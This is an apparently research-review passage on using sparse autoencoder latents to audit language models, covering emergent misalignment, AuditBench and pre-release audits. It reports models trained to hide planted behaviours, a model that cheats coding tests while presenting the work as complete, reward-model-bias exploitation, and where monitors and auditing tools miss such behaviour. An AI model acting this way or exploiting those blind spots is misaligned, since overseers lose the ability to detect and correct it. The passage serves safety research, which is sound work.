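A latent that detects a concern may also fail to steer it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gave a sample of latents from Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate a latent match the tokens its direction promotes. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent makes the model favour the promoted tokens. Few latents scored highly on both. One early-layer latent fired on the word "primary", but amplifying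 it strongly made the model repeat "school".

The output score takes one run of the model per latent and needs no examples of the concern. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering, keeping only latents with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average result from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare the filtered results with the benchmark's original ones, 0.19 and 0.14, so part of that improvement appeared before any filtering. Asking the model to include the concept scored about 1.07.

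An auditor should not use the output score to discard latents that only detect a concern, such as a latent that fires when the model recognises a test.

### When a concept's score is spread thin

Feature splitting makes it harder to find a concept by comparing texts that contain it with texts that don't, because each fragment fires on only some of the examples. Suppose an auditor has 35 texts with the concern, and one broad latent fires on 28 of them. If a wider dictionary splits that latent into eleven fragments that divide the 28 texts evenly, each fragment fires on only two or three.

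Irrelevant latents can match that by chance. With 12 million live latents and an L0 of 100, the average latent fires on one token in 120,000, or about one text in 1,200 if each text has 100 tokens. If every irrelevant latent fired at this rate, about 44 of them would fire on at least three of the 35 texts, and about 4,900 on at least two, but we would expect none to fire on 28. The broad latent would therefore be easy to identify, while its fragments would be hard to distinguish from thousands of irrelevant latents.

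More examples help here too. With 350 texts, each fragment would fire on about 25, far more than expected by chance. Starting from the broad latent in a narrower dictionary, as in the weekday example, would also help.

In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) found signs that ranking latents by contrast score can miss relevant ones in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. Most latents with low contrast scores pointed in a different direction from a probe for the target behaviour, but a few were closely aligned with it. When they kept the top 50 latents and replaced the next 50 with a random selection from ranks 51 to 150, some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100.

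One remedy is to add a high-ranking latent's nearest neighbours to the shortlist, weighted by their similarity to it. This raised the success rate of steering in all 24 combinations of two models, three tasks and four ranking methods, by a median of about 1.2 percentage points. The small gain suggests that the original shortlists already contained most of the useful latents. But the method considers only neighbours that already rank fairly high, so it can't recover a fragment with a very low score.

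### Width and the removal of chosen knowledge

One way to test a shortlist is to suppress its latents and check whether this removes the target and leaves other things intact. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) ran this test at five dictionary widths from 4K to 64K in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*. They fine-tuned four models on question-and-answer texts about fictional authors, then tried to make each model forget one author at a time.

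For each author, the method ranked latents by how much more active they were, on average, on texts about that author than on texts about the others. It then suppressed the top 50 to 500 latents, suppressing those with higher scores more strongly. Selectivity is the increase in the model's loss on the chosen author divided by the increase on the authors it should remember. A value of 1 means the loss rose equally on both.

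They also measured how much the chosen author's texts and the other authors' texts activated the same latents. Among the 2,048 latents with the highest contrast scores, the overlap in the table is the number active on both sets of texts divided by the number active on either.

| Model | Selectivity at 4K | Selectivity at 64K | Overlap at 4K | Overlap at 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 | 0.89 | 0.995 |
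| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

Greater width clearly improved selectivity in the two largest models. The gain in GPT-2 Medium is less certain because the 95% interval at 64K is ±0.86. In GPT-2 Small, selectivity fell slightly. Hatua and colleagues suggest that a wider dictionary helps only if the model itself keeps the pieces of knowledge reasonably separate. The overlap results fit this explanation, since overlap fell in the three larger models but rose in GPT-2 Small.

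Other effects of width may account for part of the improvement. The 2,048 latents used to measure overlap are half of the narrowest dictionary but only 3% of the widest. When Hatua and colleagues included all live latents, overlap fell only from 0.90 to 0.80 in GPT-2 Large, but from 0.94 to 0.33 in Llama. Similarly, suppressing 500 latents affects 12% of a 4K dictionary but less than 1% of a 64K one.

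The models also ran on the dictionary's reconstruction of their activations, and errors in that reconstruction raise the loss on every author. If a narrow dictionary reconstructs badly, these errors could bring selectivity closer to 1 even when the shortlist is good. This may partly explain GPT-2 Large's selectivity of 1.08.

The results are moderately encouraging for an auditor. Shortlists of 50 to 500 latents became more precise at 64K despite splitting, at least in the larger models. But the auditor would need to know which knowledge to look for and have texts about it. The study also did not include dictionaries with a million latents or more.

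### Latents compared with ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built from latents with ordinary probes on 113 tasks, from identifying basketball players to detecting spam. To build the latent-based classifiers, they ranked latents by contrast, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on the activity of those latents. The ordinary probes used the full activation vector.

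On average, the latent-based classifiers did worse, even in conditions where a dictionary of meaningful concepts might have helped, such as when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test texts differed from the training texts. Kantamneni and colleagues then simulated someone who tries every method and chooses the one that does best on validation data. With ample balanced data, this person would choose latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option slightly lowered the average result.

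Some apparent advantages of SAE latents came from comparing them with weak baselines. Latents that could use every token in a text beat probes limited to the last token on 19.6% of the tasks tested. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the probes access to all tokens too, the share fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong alternative.

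Dictionary width made almost no difference between 16K and 1 million latents, though narrower dictionaries did very slightly better on average. A higher L0 clearly helped. On this evidence, an auditor who wants to detect a known concern has no reason to use a wider dictionary.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion on a task closer to auditing. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples, and SAE latents did worse than ordinary linear probes. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

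The problem may be current dictionaries more than the idea of sparse concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) replaced the SAE's one-step encoder with a slower calculation that chooses the active latents separately for each example, and learned the dictionary by an older method. This did better than ordinary probes on Pythia-70M, and better than one common type of SAE on all eight datasets for Gemma 2 2B. But in experiments on artificial data, both ways of learning a dictionary failed when the number of concepts was large, so the method does not yet solve the problem for wide dictionaries.

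### Concepts nobody listed

Supporters of SAEs reply that these comparisons test the wrong use. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that probing and steering both begin with a concept someone has already named, while a dictionary is most useful for finding concepts nobody has specified. An auditor has to train a new probe for every new concern but can search the same dictionary repeatedly. Kantamneni and colleagues partly agree, because a probe gives one overall direction while latents can reveal several separate patterns.

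The best comparative evidence comes from studies of text datasets. To find out what makes readers click on news headlines, Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked latents that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a model directly or using older topic-analysis methods, and human raters found them more helpful.

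Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a method closely related to SAEs to study how a language model writes rhyming couplets. A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended with that word. Changing the latent's activity confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers did not have to guess the word beforehand, which a probe would have required.

Peng and colleagues also argue that gaps in latents matter less for discovery. Once a latent suggests a concept, a researcher can label texts for that concept directly and test the idea without using the latent again. This protects against false leads, but it doesn't help find concepts that have no latent. In the artificial-data test by Korznikov and colleagues, most of the true directions had no latent.

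Discoveries made with a dictionary also need strong baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. In a dictionary of 1 million latents, they found one that fired on ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical, which led them to estimate that about 25% of the labels were wrong. They later found the same problem with an ordinary probe, although the latent was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

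*Position* counts auditing among the promising uses of SAEs, but the discoveries it describes in detail concern headlines, rhymes and arithmetic, none of which was deliberately hidden. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that SAEs, probes and even causal tests can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An auditor can run the same search on such a network to see whether it produces an equally alarming shortlist.

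## How many latents auditors have checked and what they found

OpenAI researchers tested 2,000 of the 2.1 million latents in a dictionary for GPT-4o, in two batches of 1,000, and found 20 that strongly affect whether the model misbehaves. They already knew how the model misbehaved and had prompts that showed it. In later audits, an AI investigator had to work out an unknown behaviour, and dictionaries added little to what it could learn by talking to the model.

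### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o gives malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for its cause in the model's activations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with bad answers. Each set covered one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. After training on wrong car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

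Their dictionary covers the middle layer of GPT-4o and keeps 64 latents active on each token. They narrowed its 2.1 million latents in four steps:

1. Run the original model and the misaligned ones on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and average each latent's activity over all tokens.
2. Rank the latents by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
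3. Amplify each of these in the original GPT-4o at a fixed strength, and keep the 40 that produce the most misalignment.
4. Test those 40 at 15 strengths, choose for each the highest strength that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the ten with the strongest effect.

The shortlist of 1,000 contains one in every 2,100 latents in the dictionary. Even at one answer per prompt, steering with each latent in the full dictionary would take more than 92 million answers, compared with 44,000 for the shortlist. The ranking was clearly informative, because if the final ten were the only such latents in the dictionary, a random 1,000 would have had about a 0.5% chance of including any of them.

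The latent with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, fires on quotes from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. The next three respond to sarcastic advice, satire, and sarcasm in fiction. Suppressing the ten latents in misaligned models made their answers less misaligned.

The ten were originally ranked 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. A shortlist of 100 would have included only the four strongest. None of the ten came from the last 400 places, so the list was probably long enough to include the strongest latents of this kind, although nobody tested the rest of the dictionary.

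Some of the ten latents may represent parts of the same concept. Four concern sarcasm or satire, and their decoder directions are the most similar in the group. Wang and colleagues conclude that these four are related but not equivalent.

### How much the investigators knew beforehand

Wang and colleagues describe their audit as relatively straightforward. Other researchers had already identified the misbehaviour, a grading model could detect it easily, and suitable prompts were available. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so misalignment was likely to be among the most noticeable changes in the model.

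To see how much the prompts mattered, Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The four strongest latents ranked between 45th and 73rd. Four of the other six stayed in the top 1,000, and two dropped out. An auditor who didn't know how the model misbehaved would therefore have come across the toxic persona latent by reading the top 100, but would have had to recognise its importance from the examples. They did not repeat the steering test without the 44 prompts.

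Once an auditor knows which latent matters, monitoring it takes little work, however wide the dictionary is, and can give early warning of misalignment. The toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Among the mixtures tested, the score first rose at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but still scored zero for misalignment.

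The same latent was not very active in models fine-tuned on answers written by people, though some of these models became slightly misaligned. Wang and colleagues suspect that this misalignment had a different cause, because those models also became incoherent. An auditor who monitored only this latent would probably have missed the problem.

### The latents that became less active

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, reports a search of the other end of the ranking, the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most after the harmful fine-tuning. This time the main test was to amplify each latent in the misaligned models and see whether the models' answers improved.

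Amplifying the latent that fell most worked best, bringing misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model while keeping incoherent answers below 1%. The other nine latents in the top ten also reduced misalignment but made the answers less coherent.

GPT-5's description of the best latent was "instructional explanatory content". The latent fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and OpenAI interprets it as part of the model's usual helpful persona.

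Suppressing the helpful latents in the original model often caused little misalignment. An audit that only tests which latents can cause misbehaviour could therefore miss latents that help prevent it. The second search may also have stopped too early, since two of its ten best latents ranked 860th and 950th.

### A repetition with 131,072 latents

Other researchers repeated the investigation on two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Their dictionaries had 131,072 latents. They calculated how fine-tuning had changed the average activation just before the model's reply and shortlisted the 200 latents whose decoder directions were most similar to that change.

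For one layer of each model, they inspected all 200 latents using labels from Claude. They also used steering to measure each latent's effect on answers to 32 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. They selected ten latents in each model, including ones for an evil persona, psychological manipulation, fictional villains and sarcasm. Removing the ten from a single layer significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers, but not to zero.

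Many of the selected latents also became more active after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though the increase was smaller. An auditor who compared only the original and misaligned models might attribute the whole increase to harmful training. A model fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field is a useful control.

The similar findings suggest that 131,072 latents can be enough to represent broad personas. But the models, training data and ranking rules differed from OpenAI's, so the two studies do not measure the effect of width.

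### AuditBench: searching for an unknown behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether various tools help an investigator who does not know what is wrong with a model. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing a fictional model that behaves that way. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour, which gave 56 models.

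The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model and had one extra tool in most tests. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the audit 16 times for every model and tool.

The SAE tool shows latents from layer 50 on a fixed set of 50 prompts. It starts with the 50 strongest latents at each token. Even if the prompts were only 20 tokens long, this unfiltered output would contain 50,000 entries, many of them repeats. Claude Haiku removes latents that concern syntax or other low-level details, then scores whether the remaining latents at each position share a theme. The tool discards positions that score below 0.4. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this threshold using 12 of the models, because lower ones let through too much noise and higher ones removed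 too many positions.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs, and SAEs helped little for any type of model. The best tool raised success to 58.0%. It has another model write up to 100 text openings, which the target then continues without the usual chat format. When the investigator had the same kind of access but had to write the openings itself, its success rate was more than 20 percentage points lower, no better than with chat alone. In two thirds of those runs, it never used the tool.

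SAEs did help in one case, where the model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator identified this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool showed latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy until the bias became clear.

If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 32 runs, a gap this large in favour of SAEs would have occurred less than 1% of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues selected the case from 56 models, so luck may explain some of the gap, but the latents were relevant, which suggests that the SAEs did help. Two of the prompting tools also helped, each succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

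### Relevant latents and the wrong questions

Another model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results and presenting it as a complete solution. The SAE tool showed a closely related latent, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". But the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, which did not reveal the cheating.

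To get from that label to the answer, the investigator would have had to think of a specific form of cheating and then set an impossible problem with known test cases. The latent is easy to recognise as evidence for this hypothesis once someone has proposed it, but proposing it is harder because the latent would also fire in a model that solves programming problems honestly.

The same difficulty arises with tools that don't use latents. One model became drastically more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and another tool provided written summaries that described the escalation directly. The investigator misread it as flattery and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool surfaces useful evidence but doesn't improve the investigator's results.

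Extra evidence can also distract the investigator. On models trained by the more effective method to hide their behaviour, tools that use internal activations lowered the investigator's success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone.

### Latents inspected before a model's release

Developers have also used latents in pre-release audits. The audit in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) mainly examined whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. As training progressed, one latent, labelled "fake or suspicious content", became more active on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. Suppressing such latents tended to make the model behave unethically more often.

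In one test, the unmodified model refused to train another system on user data marked "Do Not Use". When the latent was suppressed, the model used the data and acknowledged that this violated the policy. Suppression also made the model mention being tested much less often, according to Transformer's news report on the audit, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*.

Anthropic then checked whether four of these latents could predict ordinary behaviour without steering. It had an earlier version of the model answer each of 100 tempting prompts ten times. Among answers that did not mention a test, the latents predicted misaligned ones only slightly better than chance. Anthropic concluded that the latents explain a small part of the variation in behaviour. In all the suppression experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still behaved about as well as two earlier Claude models, or better.

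This is useful evidence about evaluation awareness, but four latents selected for one concern cannot rule out other concerns. The same limit applies when developers monitor latents during training. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic trained a dictionary on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a page of notes on the model's system card, lists latents for "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass" among its examples. Another page, *Section 4b*, describes an automated system that monitored samples from training using latents for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. Monitoring more transcripts takes more work, but the system can only check for concerns that someone has already matched to latents.

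### Describing activations without a dictionary

Some newer tools describe an activation directly in words, so an auditor doesn't need to label latents or choose among them. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the text it came from is in French. In AuditBench, activation oracles did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. They identified the bias against AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs, compared with 8 for SAEs.

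A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the audited model to work together. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a description z. The other, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation R(z). Training minimises the average value of:

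loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns to reduce this error directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Both copies first train on summaries written by Claude, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. The NLAs explained 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations after this first stage, and 60 to 80% after the main training.

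As with an SAE, the loss rewards accurate reconstruction but not truth or readability. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, but paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly.

With an NLA, the work of an audit grows with the number of tokens examined rather than the number of dictionary entries. Each description takes about 500 tokens. Descriptions of 720,000 activations would contain as much text as the labels for 12 million latents. The labels can be reused on any text, but every new activation needs a new description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens.

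### What the descriptions get right and wrong

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. When an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian, the NLAs' descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model had mistaken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

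NLAs also detected signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. They flagged 4% of transcripts from real coding sessions. These rates depend on an arbitrary choice to read 50 tokens per transcript. In one blackmail scenario, the NLA check missed many cases where the model said outright that it suspected a test.

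The descriptions often contain false details. For text about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA named a specific source that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims were more reliable when they described the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred on several nearby tokens. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but has no similar way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

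The question put to an activation oracle can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by as much as 10%. One oracle gave a made-up reason, involving memorable brand names, for an answer about bypassing electronic locks. The researchers had trained these oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, which probably made such errors worse.

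An SAE is less likely than an NLA to add details that the activation does not contain, because its encoder does a simple calculation, while an NLA's verbalizer can add its own inferences. But an SAE is also less flexible, because it can only represent what is in the activation with a fixed set of latents.

### When the dictionary lacks the important concept

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the tools by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The audited model had been trained on fictional research about 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It had then learned to exploit most of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. To succeed, the auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting reward-model biases.

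The auditor could discover this with an NLA, without access to the model's training data. SAEs did not reliably improve success in any condition. Their latents revealed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

The most likely explanation is that the dictionary was trained on generic text that did not include the fictional research. In an earlier study of the same hidden motive, Bricken and colleagues found that an SAE helped only if its training text included that research. The NLA was also trained on text without the research, but its two parts started as copies of the audited model, which had already learned about it.

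In this test, the output of NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned specific biases but did not mention reward models. When the auditor could search just the model's pre-training text, it found the fictional research so easily that the NLA did not help.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Results from deliberately altered models may not apply to ordinary misbehaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour that arose naturally in existing models, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misread the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it misread the range in 1 of 30.

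Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. It always saw the transcript, and in some tests it could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or an NLA. The SAE tool showed the 15 strongest latents at up to 32 tokens per request, so with five requests Claude could see up to 2,400 entries for each prediction.

None of the tools improved the predictions. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, SAEs changed the AUC by between −0.005 and +0.004, depending on the settings. Karvonen and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, without success.

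The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the causal link between them. The NLA output included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. In a model with a planted behaviour, an auditor can look for concepts that do not belong in the conversation, but a natural behaviour may have an ordinary cause already visible in the prompt, such as the name "max".

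Karvonen and colleagues also question how much auditors need these tools to generate hypotheses. They gave older Claude models short descriptions of four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with NLAs, including the Russian reply. For every behaviour, the models named the cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. It may be harder to determine which guess is correct, which auditors can do directly by editing the prompt. A full investigation of this kind costs about $1 to $2.

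### The latents checked

The counts below mean different things because OpenAI tested every latent on its shortlists by steering, while the AI investigators in the later studies read lists of labels with many repeats.

| Investigation | Dictionary | Rule for the shortlist | Number examined | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2.1M latents, GPT-4o | largest rise after harmful fine-tuning | 1,000, then 40, then 10 | steering | ten that strongly controlled misalignment |
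| OpenAI follow-up | same | largest fall after harmful fine-tuning | 1,000 | steering | ten that restored good behaviour, one with almost no loss of coherence |
| Repetition on open models | 131,072 latents, Llama and Qwen | closest in direction to the change in activations | 200 per layer | reading and steering | ten in each model; removing them reduced misalignment |
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | about 2M latents | estimated effect on the answer | 100 in each of two cases | steering | same latent ranked first in both |
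| Sheshadri and colleagues | public SAE, Llama 3.3 70B | 50 strongest per token on 50 prompts, then filters | varied with the filters | investigator's ten guesses | little benefit overall; 1 to 8 successes in 16 on one model |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | related to recognising a test | 4 in the prediction test | suppression and prediction | some effect on behaviour, but weak prediction |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | SAE trained on generic text, Claude Haiku 3.5 | chosen by the investigator | varied by run | finding the hidden motive | no reliable benefit |
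| Karvonen and colleagues | Gemma Scope 2 and a Qwen3-8B SAE | 15 strongest at chosen tokens | up to 2,400 entries per prediction | predicting the effect of an edit | no benefit |

OpenAI's two searches covered about 0.1% of the dictionary. The researchers did not choose those latents at random, so statistical bounds for random samples do not apply to the other 99.9%. A latent that matters only in situations outside the 44 prompts could have ranked anywhere.

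### Which failures a wider dictionary could fix

None of these audits varied only the dictionary's width, so they cannot show directly how width affects an auditor's success. However, some of the failures have identifiable causes.

For the programming cheat, the dictionary already had a relevant latent and the tool displayed it. A wider dictionary might have offered a more specific latent, but it might also have filled more of the 50 places at each token with fragments of the same concept. A better investigator, or a tool that turned each latent into several concrete tests, would address the problem more directly. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between tools and investigators to narrow as models improve.

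At any width, an auditor can miss a latent if none of the prompts activate it. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that use activations helped the investigator find this behavior. The SAE tool always used the same 50 generic prompts, so a latent that fires only when the user claims to work at Anthropic would have had little chance to appear. A tool that had the target model write user messages succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because some of these imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic.

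The hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5 points to a gap in the dictionary, but training a wider one on the same generic text would probably not have filled it. Training text had a similar effect in the replication on open models. In an initial comparison, dictionaries trained on ordinary pre-training text surfaced substantially fewer latents related to misalignment than dictionaries trained on chat.

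In a failure caused by width, the concept would occur in the dictionary's training text but too rarely to receive a latent, while a wider dictionary trained on the same text would have one. To find such a case, researchers could give the same investigator several dictionaries that differ only in width and use labelled examples to check which contain the concept.
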